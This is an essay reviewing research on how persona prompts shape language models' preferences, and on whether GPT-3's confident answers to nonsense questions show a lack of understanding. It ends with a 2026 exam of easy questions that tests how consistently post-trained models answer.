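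The correlation of 0.96 and the changes in rank come from the same answers. A model can consistently prefer preventing a nuclear war to receiving a dollar without consistently ranking one of two similar outcomes above the other. The shifts were also partly predictable, since all five models favoured poorer countries more than usual in the video script and richer ones more than usual with no setting. A model could therefore have a stable disposition that depends on the setting, even though a single ranking for the model would be misleading.

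These findings don't show what a base model would do, because Trhlik and colleagues didn't test any. They suggest that the effect of the setting comes from the variety of views in pretraining text, and Reddit posts and school essays do differ in the ways one would expect. But post-training could also explain the effect.

### How far persona effects carry over

In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied whether a persona prompt that changes a model's answers in one test has the same effect in another model or prompt. They used seven pairs of models, each a base model with 7 to 9 billion weights and its post-trained version. The prompts described a person, gave a situation and ended with a choice between A and B. Four examples showed the format so that the base models could also answer.

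Zhou and colleagues changed one attribute at a time, such as the person's tolerance for risk, and measured

d = log(p_A / p_B) with one value − log(p_A / p_B) with the other

If the probability of A rises from 50 percent for a cautious person to 73 percent for a risk-taker, d is about 1. The researchers measured 57 attributes in this way and then tried to predict each effect in the post-trained model, y, from the same effect in its base model, x. The simplest prediction multiplies every effect by one number g, so that ŷ = gx. They scored the predictions on new questions with

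Q² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σy²

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 if they are no better than assuming that the persona has no effect. (The study also weights the questions and attributes to balance them.)

In each of the seven pairs, scaling the base model's persona effects by a single multiplier predicted the post-trained model's effects with a Q² between 0.62 and 0.79. Post-training weakened the effects in some pairs and made them up to five times stronger in others. Predictions based on a different post-trained model had a median Q² of only 0.47. Much of how a post-trained model responds to a persona is therefore already present in its base model. This is good evidence that base models have a stable disposition to change in certain ways when the character changes.

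Post-training scaled some effects more than others. In OLMo-3, training on example conversations strengthened the effects of most attributes but weakened the effect of gender in all three types of question. Giving each attribute its own multiplier for each type of question raised Q² for the OLMo-3 predictions by 0.031. Using multipliers from other models, with only their overall strength adjusted, lowered Q² by an average of 0.018. Rewording the prompts made earlier multipliers less useful in all six pairs tested, but changing the examples or the person's country often didn't.

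A persona effect can also nearly vanish when the prompt contains more information. When Zhou and colleagues added a trait to a full description of a person, the trait changed the base models' answers only 2 to 10 percent as much as it did alone. Effects this small are sensitive to rounding in the computation, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, testing "is a risk-taker" alone may reveal little about how a base model will write a risk-taker whose job, family and history are also described.

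A stronger response to a persona is also not necessarily more accurate. Zhou and colleagues used American survey data to check whether the models predicted the right direction for differences between groups, such as younger and older people. The post-trained models were right 57 to 70 percent of the time and the base models 54 to 70 percent, while two halves of the human sample agreed 95 percent of the time. Post-training clearly improved only Llama 3.1.

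### Whether personas share preferences

The characters a model plays can have opposite preferences and still depend on some of the same internal mechanisms. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for these mechanisms in two post-trained models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. They had each model choose repeatedly between two tasks, such as a mathematics problem and a piece of fiction, and calculated from its choices how strongly it preferred each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict those preferences from the model's activations.

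The researchers trained the probe on the ordinary assistant and tested it while Gemma played other characters, including an evil one. The evil character's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, so a probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences should have done worse than chance. Instead, its predictions correlated at +0.24 with the evil character's preferences. The probe also predicted every other character's choices better than the assistant's preferences did.

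Gilg and colleagues tested whether the direction affects choices by adding it to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. Across six characters, the chance that Gemma chose the first task went from about 5 percent at one extreme to 95 percent at the other. On open-ended questions, pushing in the same direction made the evil character more evil but didn't make the assistant evil.

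The characters seem to share a way of representing what the current character prefers, while their preferences differ. This counts against the idea that the same agent, with its own aims, is behind every character, since we might expect such an agent to shift all their preferences in the same direction. Gilg and colleagues looked for a common shift and found no clear sign of one. But a correlation of 0.24 is modest, so the characters may also rely on separate mechanisms.

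The result is also less certain outside Gemma. The same kind of steering had no comparable effect on Qwen, and a probe trained on Qwen's ordinary assistant predicted almost nothing about a version fine-tuned to be sadistic. Characters created by a prompt may share more internal mechanisms than characters created by training, or characters may be more separate in the larger model. Neither model was a base model, so the study can't show whether the shared direction forms in pretraining. Giving Gemma's base version the same choices, written as a transcript or a story, would test this directly.

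## What imitated mistakes show about understanding

In July 2020 the software engineer Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3, then purely a base model, how many eyes a giraffe has, and it answered two. When he asked how many eyes the sun has, it answered one. GPT-3 may have learned too little about the sun to identify the question as absurd, or it may have been continuing a transcript in which somebody answers every question. The same uncertainty applies to any mistake that a model could have picked up from its prompt or training text.

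### The nonsense questions

*Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (Lacker, 2020) used OpenAI's suggested prompt for question answering, which contained five sensible questions, each with a confident answer. GPT-3 did well on ordinary questions, though it rated a pencil heavier than a toaster. It also answered nonsense questions, explaining how to "sporgle a morgle" and saying that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen.

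Some of the wrong answers contained real knowledge. GPT-3 named James I when asked who was president of the United States in 1620, and Richard Bennett when asked about 1650. Lacker called these good guesses, because both men held power over part of what later became the United States. He also warned that GPT-3's behaviour could change drastically with the prompt, and noted that his own prompt included no nonsense questions.

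Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied on Twitter that GPT-3 was only continuing the transcript as the AI in it would, not trying to be right. He added an introduction to the prompt describing a "brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and included two examples of nonsense. GPT-3 then gave that reply to some of Lacker's questions. According to *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, Cammarata had tried only a few prompts and thought he might have been lucky.

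That post tested the idea on more questions, using a longer list of examples and always taking the most probable token. The last row of the table counts sensible questions that resembled the nonsense examples in the prompt. The post leaves these out of its total score.

| Kind of question | Example | Rejected as nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | How much does red weigh? | 14 of 15 |
| Common and factual | How is paper made? | 0 of 10 |
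| Less common or more complicated | Should advertising be outlawed? | 2 of 10 |
| About physically impossible things | Can I jump to the moon? | 0 of 6 |
| Sensible but unknowable | What have I got in my pocket? | 5 of 10 |
| Similar to a nonsense example | How do you spackle a wall? | 6 of 8 |

GPT-3 clearly picked up something about nonsense from a handful of examples, but it also picked up their wording. At first it rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", apparently because every example that began with "How" was nonsense. Adding two sensible examples that began with "How" fixed this, and the table lists the question as a success. GPT-3 also rejected three sensible questions about rainbows in Hawaii, apparently because one of the nonsense examples mentioned rainbows and Hawaii.

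*Large Language models and the reverse turing test* (Sejnowski, 2022) reprints a June 2022 article from The Economist in which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published similar questions. He and his colleague David Bender asked GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and it answered October 2016. It also answered that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. He concluded that there were no concepts behind its answers, only a vast amount of absorbed text.

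A LessWrong user called rictic replied with a prompt much like Cammarata's and reported that GPT-3 could often distinguish Hofstadter's nonsense from real questions. The computer scientist Ernest Davis suspected that it was separating common questions from unusual ones. To test this, Davis (2022) wrote odd but meaningful questions. He also let GPT-3 answer "I don't know", since people may say "yo be real" to a question merely because nobody could be expected to know the answer.

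GPT-3 still answered "Yo be real" when Davis asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It answered "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. But when asked about the prophet Amos, it said it didn't know his mother's name and rejected the question about his pet lobster's name as nonsense. Davis judged that GPT-3 did better than chance in a very small sample, but not reliably.

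By 2022 OpenAI also offered post-trained versions of GPT-3, and neither Hofstadter nor Davis specified which version he used, so their exchanges are weaker evidence about base models than Lacker's. Aaronson recalls in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* that Hofstadter, Davis and others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. The two groups mostly agreed about what the model did. A year later Hofstadter revised his view of deep learning in a podcast interview, excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*.

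### The argument from error

Hofstadter's argument has roughly this form:

1. GPT-3 gave a date for the bridge's second trip across Egypt.
2. A system that understood bridges and countries would recognise the question as nonsense.
3. A system that recognised the question as nonsense would object to it.
4. Therefore GPT-3 does not understand bridges and countries.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and nobody disputes the first. The prompting results are evidence against the third. In Lacker's prompt, the person giving the answers never objects to anything, so a model that predicts this person's next line is likely to answer whether or not it represents the question as absurd. Sejnowski repeated two of Hofstadter's questions and got confident answers. When he added a line saying that the speaker replies "Nonsense" to nonsense, GPT-3 rejected both questions but still answered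 one about the 1992 Olympics. Only the added line had changed, so GPT-3 must have had some information that distinguished the two nonsense questions from the Olympics question, which its first answers had not revealed.

This defeats the argument as it stands but doesn't establish the opposite conclusion. GPT-3 could have told the questions apart by a crude cue, such as how rarely the words "bridge" and "transported" appear together. Even if all the premises were true, a few blunders wouldn't be enough to support Hofstadter's broader claim that GPT-3 had no concepts at all.

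The invented details suggest that GPT-3 had no settled belief about the bridge. It gave the record for walking across the English Channel as 18 hours and 33 minutes in Hofstadter's exchange and 10 hours and 33 minutes in Sejnowski's. The date it gave for the bridge's journey also changed, from 2016 to 1978. Because the answers varied in this way, they resemble invented birthdays more than popular myths.

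### When the prompt gives the answer away

A defender of Hofstadter can reply that the new prompts make the task much easier because they include a warning that some questions will be nonsense. Suppose that without the warning, one question in 10,000 is nonsense. To become 80 percent sure that a particular question is nonsense, a reader needs evidence that raises the odds from 1:9,999 to 4:1, a factor of about 40,000. If the warning raises the starting probability to one third, the evidence only has to multiply the odds by eight. A few suspicious word combinations might be enough for that, but a factor of 40,000 probably requires a good grasp of the subject.

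The scores from 2020 support this reply. Even when questions resembling the examples were excluded, GPT-3 rejected 93 percent of the nonsense questions and 19 percent of the sensible ones. If one question in a hundred were nonsense, a speaker with these rates would be wrong in about 19 of every 20 objections. Objecting rarely was therefore correct as text prediction when nothing in the prompt called for objections. But a model with a better grasp of the questions could have objected to the worst of them even without such a prompt.

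If defenders of GPT-3 explain every success by the model's understanding and every failure by a bad prompt, no result could count against them. Sejnowski comes close to this with his "mirror hypothesis", which holds that a model may reflect the intelligence of its interviewer, so that clever prompts produce clever answers. He proposes having people rate the intelligence of both sides of many interviews, and predicts that the two sets of ratings will correlate highly. But raters who read a whole transcript may give both sides credit for an interesting conversation, so separate groups would have to rate each side without seeing the other. Even then, a high correlation wouldn't explain how GPT-3 supplied facts that an interviewer didn't know.

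Comparing answers to different questions under the same prompt is a better test. If a speaker has already objected to one absurd question, unwillingness to object doesn't explain why the speaker accepts another. In the 2020 test, GPT-3 rejected a question about how many kidneys a pencil has, but under the same prompt it gave a formula for the volume of a square and answered "Yes" to "Can I walk to mars?" These answers are better evidence of missing knowledge than any in Lacker's or Hofstadter's transcripts.

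A researcher could also measure how far the content of a question changes the probability of an objection. Let p be that probability, and let

D = log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

where p₁ is for a nonsense question and p₂ is for a sensible question with similar words. If the announcement changes only how common the model expects nonsense to be, it adds the same amount to both terms and D stays the same. Suppose that after an announcement p₁ is 80 percent and p₂ is 10 percent. The odds are then 4 to 1 and 1 to 9, a ratio of 36. Without the announcement, the same ratio might appear as 0.36 percent against 0.01 percent. Someone who sampled a few answers would see no objections at all, but the probabilities would still show that the model was treating the questions differently.

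The test would need many pairs, including unusual but meaningful questions like Davis's, and a comparison with a program that uses only word frequencies. Before running it, the researcher would have to fix the prompts and the list of phrases that count as objections. If D were no larger for GPT-3 than for the simple program, the claim that GPT-3 understood the questions but was playing along would fail.

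### Predicting a mistake and making one

Defenders of language models sometimes argue that predicting another person's mistake takes more knowledge than making it. A chess beginner can lose a queen just by overlooking a threat, but someone who predicts the blunder seems to need to see the threat and know that the beginner will miss it.

When a model correctly imitates a popular myth, that is almost no evidence about whether it represents the truth. A model can predict that someone will blame bad luck on a broken mirror just by having learned that these words often occur together. Copying works as well as understanding here because the mistake is common and takes much the same form each time.

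Mistakes that follow a rule are harder to copy from memory, but a model may still be able to predict them without working out the right answer. Suppose a child always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one, even when the smaller digit is on top, and so answers 52 − 37 with 25 instead of 15. A model could predict the child's answers to thousands of new problems by learning this rule, which is no more complicated than the correct one. It would also predict the child's correct answers to problems like 58 − 37, where the faulty rule works.

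Predicting a mistake takes more knowledge when the mistake depends on the truth. The quirky models needed the correct sum to produce Bob's wrong one. Imitating both experts and beginners also takes more knowledge, though a model might learn each group's habits separately. The chess model Maia-2 kept track of threats while it imitated players who missed them. To show the same in a language model, a researcher would need mistakes in unfamiliar situations, where the model can't rely on memorised wording or use the faulty rule in place of the correct one.

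### The character's mistake and the author's

A fictional character's ignorance is seldom evidence about what the author knows. Marks and colleagues give the example of a character who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know this is false and want the character to be wrong, or may believe it, or may be otherwise unable to write the character better. The line may also serve a purpose unrelated to the character, such as using the digits in the book to send readers a coded message.

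In text written by a language model, the network has the role of the author. If it gives water's boiling point as 100°C when the speaker is a chemist and 50°C when the speaker is a confused child, the mistake is part of the child's character. If it gets the boiling point wrong for every speaker, including the chemist and the narrator, the network itself is probably mistaken. Later events in the story can also help separate the two cases. For example, if the narrator goes on to describe pasta staying hard in the child's 50°C water, the narration has kept the facts about boiling water separate from what the child believes.

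Cammarata's view attributes GPT-3's answer that the sun has one eye to the character it was writing, while Hofstadter's attributes such answers to GPT-3 itself. The results suggest that both kinds of mistake occur. When GPT-3 wrote for a speaker who objected to nonsense, it objected to many of the questions but missed the one about the volume of a square. Marks and colleagues similarly attribute miscounts of the letter R in "strawberry" to the network, because a helpful assistant would give the right number if it could.

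They count only the third possibility, a line with a purpose unrelated to the character, as evidence against the persona selection model. This makes their account hard to refute with ordinary mistakes, since nearly any mistake could come from either the character or the network. But the account does predict that a mistake caused by the network's limits should appear in the lines of every character who would need the missing knowledge. If strange mistakes occurred only in the assistant's answers, and a base model wrote the same answers correctly for other careful speakers, the network's limits would not explain those mistakes.

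### Competence and performance

A tired fluent speaker may say "the keys to the cabinet is on the table" and still know the grammar. Linguists since Noam Chomsky have distinguished competence, what a person knows, from performance, what the person does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction. A fair comparison has to control the conditions on both sides, because a person or a machine may fail for reasons unrelated to what it knows.

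*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) tested one way of drawing the distinction. Hu and Levy gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "The archer released the", and compared the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview". They also asked the same model which of the two words was more likely to come next. For grammar, they compared the probabilities of pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and asked the model which sentence was better.

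Reading the models' probabilities directly nearly always gave better results than asking them questions. The two measures agreed less as the question moved further from next-word prediction. Five of the six models had post-training, and Hu and Levy treat only the sixth, a smaller version of GPT-3, as an ordinary language model. They tried three kinds of question and included no examples in the prompts, so better prompts might have narrowed the difference. Still, the results are good evidence that a model can answer a question about language wrongly even when it assigns a higher probability to the right sentence.

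Hu and Levy suggest that a model's competence is the information in its probabilities for whole sentences, and its performance is how it responds to a prompt. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this distinction for language models. A person who misspeaks can often correct the mistake with more time, but extra time doesn't change the probabilities a network computes for the same text. Katzir therefore argues that a network's failures are failures of competence.

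Katzir is right that a fixed network doesn't get tired. But a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers does use extra time, because each step changes the text it is continuing. Hu and Levy's definition also has a weakness, because the probability of a sentence is itself an output of the model in some context, even if that context is empty, so it doesn't measure knowledge separately from behaviour. The distinction is most useful when researchers state which conditions should bring out the knowledge and then check whether they do. Without that check, they could excuse any failure by saying the model has the competence but didn't show it.

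### The sceptics' strongest case

None of this answers an argument that the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made in a 2020 paper, which doesn't rely on mistakes. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands write to each other through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their replies, although it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and takes the place of one of them. The octopus can keep up small talk, but when the other islander meets a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no way to know what bears or sticks are.

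Bender and Koller hold that meaning connects words to something outside language, including what a speaker intends to achieve with them. They argue that a system that learns only from the form of text never observes this connection, so it can't learn meaning. A better prompt wouldn't help the octopus in their thought experiment, since it would only be more text.

The argument can be read as a prediction about behaviour or as a claim about what "meaning" is. As a prediction, it has not held up well. Karvonen's chess model learned only from written moves, yet it built a representation of the board and used it to choose legal moves. Text about bears and sticks also contains far more information about them than two islanders' small talk would. As a claim about meaning, the argument is much harder to refute because no test result would count against it, but for the same reason a model's mistakes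 are not evidence for it. The argument applies most directly to base models trained only on text, since many later models also learn from images or from rewards for code that runs.

A second sceptical argument is that a model can answer correctly without understanding. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis and colleagues point out that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who can explain a rhyme scheme and answer a few well-chosen questions about it can almost certainly use it. A model might give the same answers and still misunderstand the concept in a way that no student would, so passing the exam would be much weaker evidence of understanding. They found post-trained models that often failed to apply concepts they had explained correctly. One model explained an alternating rhyme scheme, completed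 a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme.

Someone who favours the competence distinction could reply that the model knew the rhyme scheme but failed to use it. The sceptic can answer that using a concept when it is needed is a large part of understanding it. On this view, understanding requires the model to give the right answer consistently across small changes in the question, not just in response to some prompt.

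### Easy questions in late 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 post-trained models for this kind of consistency. The exam has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Every model answered each question six times, without tools.

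The researchers estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. If cⱼ is the number of correct answers to question j in six runs, then

family score = ∏ⱼ C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)

This is a strict standard. If a model makes one mistake in six runs of one question and none on the other three questions, its family score is 5/15, or 33 percent. The table gives average scores for the five best models and one of the weakest.

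| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 25.6% |

The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on one try, but averaged only 86 percent when they had to be right every time. Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these questions, lack of ability is rarely the reason. Their main evidence is that these models solved every family at least once. But that measure is easy to satisfy, because it allows 16 tries across four different questions and some questions have few plausible answers.

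Some failures on single questions, however, look more like narrow gaps in ability than random slips. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored almost the same with four tries as with one, which means that it got about 2 percent of the questions wrong nearly every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in family scores came from questions that a model never answered correctly. Different models also tended to fail the same questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though they had little trouble with the other three.

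Most of the mistakes have little to do with imitation. According to an AI judge, 73 percent were errors in reading an image, such as miscounting objects. Only 8 percent resembled the nonsense-question problem, where a model accepts a false premise or answers an altered riddle as if it were the original. In 132 failures, a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure. Of these, 42 are clear failures of performance, because the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

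Reasoning before answering also greatly improved scores on some tasks, contrary to Katzir's view that more time does not help a language model. Gemini 4 Carbon's average family score on mathematical and rule-following tasks rose from 55 percent with little reasoning to 97.5 percent with more. On tasks that required it to read an image, the gain was only 3 points.

People also made mistakes on the exam. Kelly and colleagues kept only the original questions that at least three of four people had solved, but 9 percent of individual answers to those questions were still wrong. If mistakes were independent, a person with that error rate would answer 16 questions in a row correctly only about 21 percent of the time. The real figure may be much higher, since the researchers didn't test people for consistency. They also chose questions that at least one AI model had failed, so the exam is a poor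 guide to how often models fail ordinary easy questions.

When one candidate question asked about an event that never happened, three of four people answered with the name of a real treaty. This doesn't show that they don't understand what a treaty is. People can understand a subject and still fail to notice that a question about it assumes something false, so the second premise of Hofstadter's argument from error is too strong even for people.

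People and models find different things hard, as one would expect from the potemkin argument. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects in pictures was among the easiest kinds of question for people and among the hardest for the models. When a person fails an easy task, it is often a sign that they can't do harder tasks of the same kind, but that inference is unsafe for a model. By late 2026, AI had contributed to computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow and to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, while models from several companies still miscounted coffee mugs in a picture.

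The exam did not include base models. A base model might miscount the mugs because it is imitating someone who wasn't looking carefully, so its scores would be hard to interpret unless the exam varied the speaker as well as the question.
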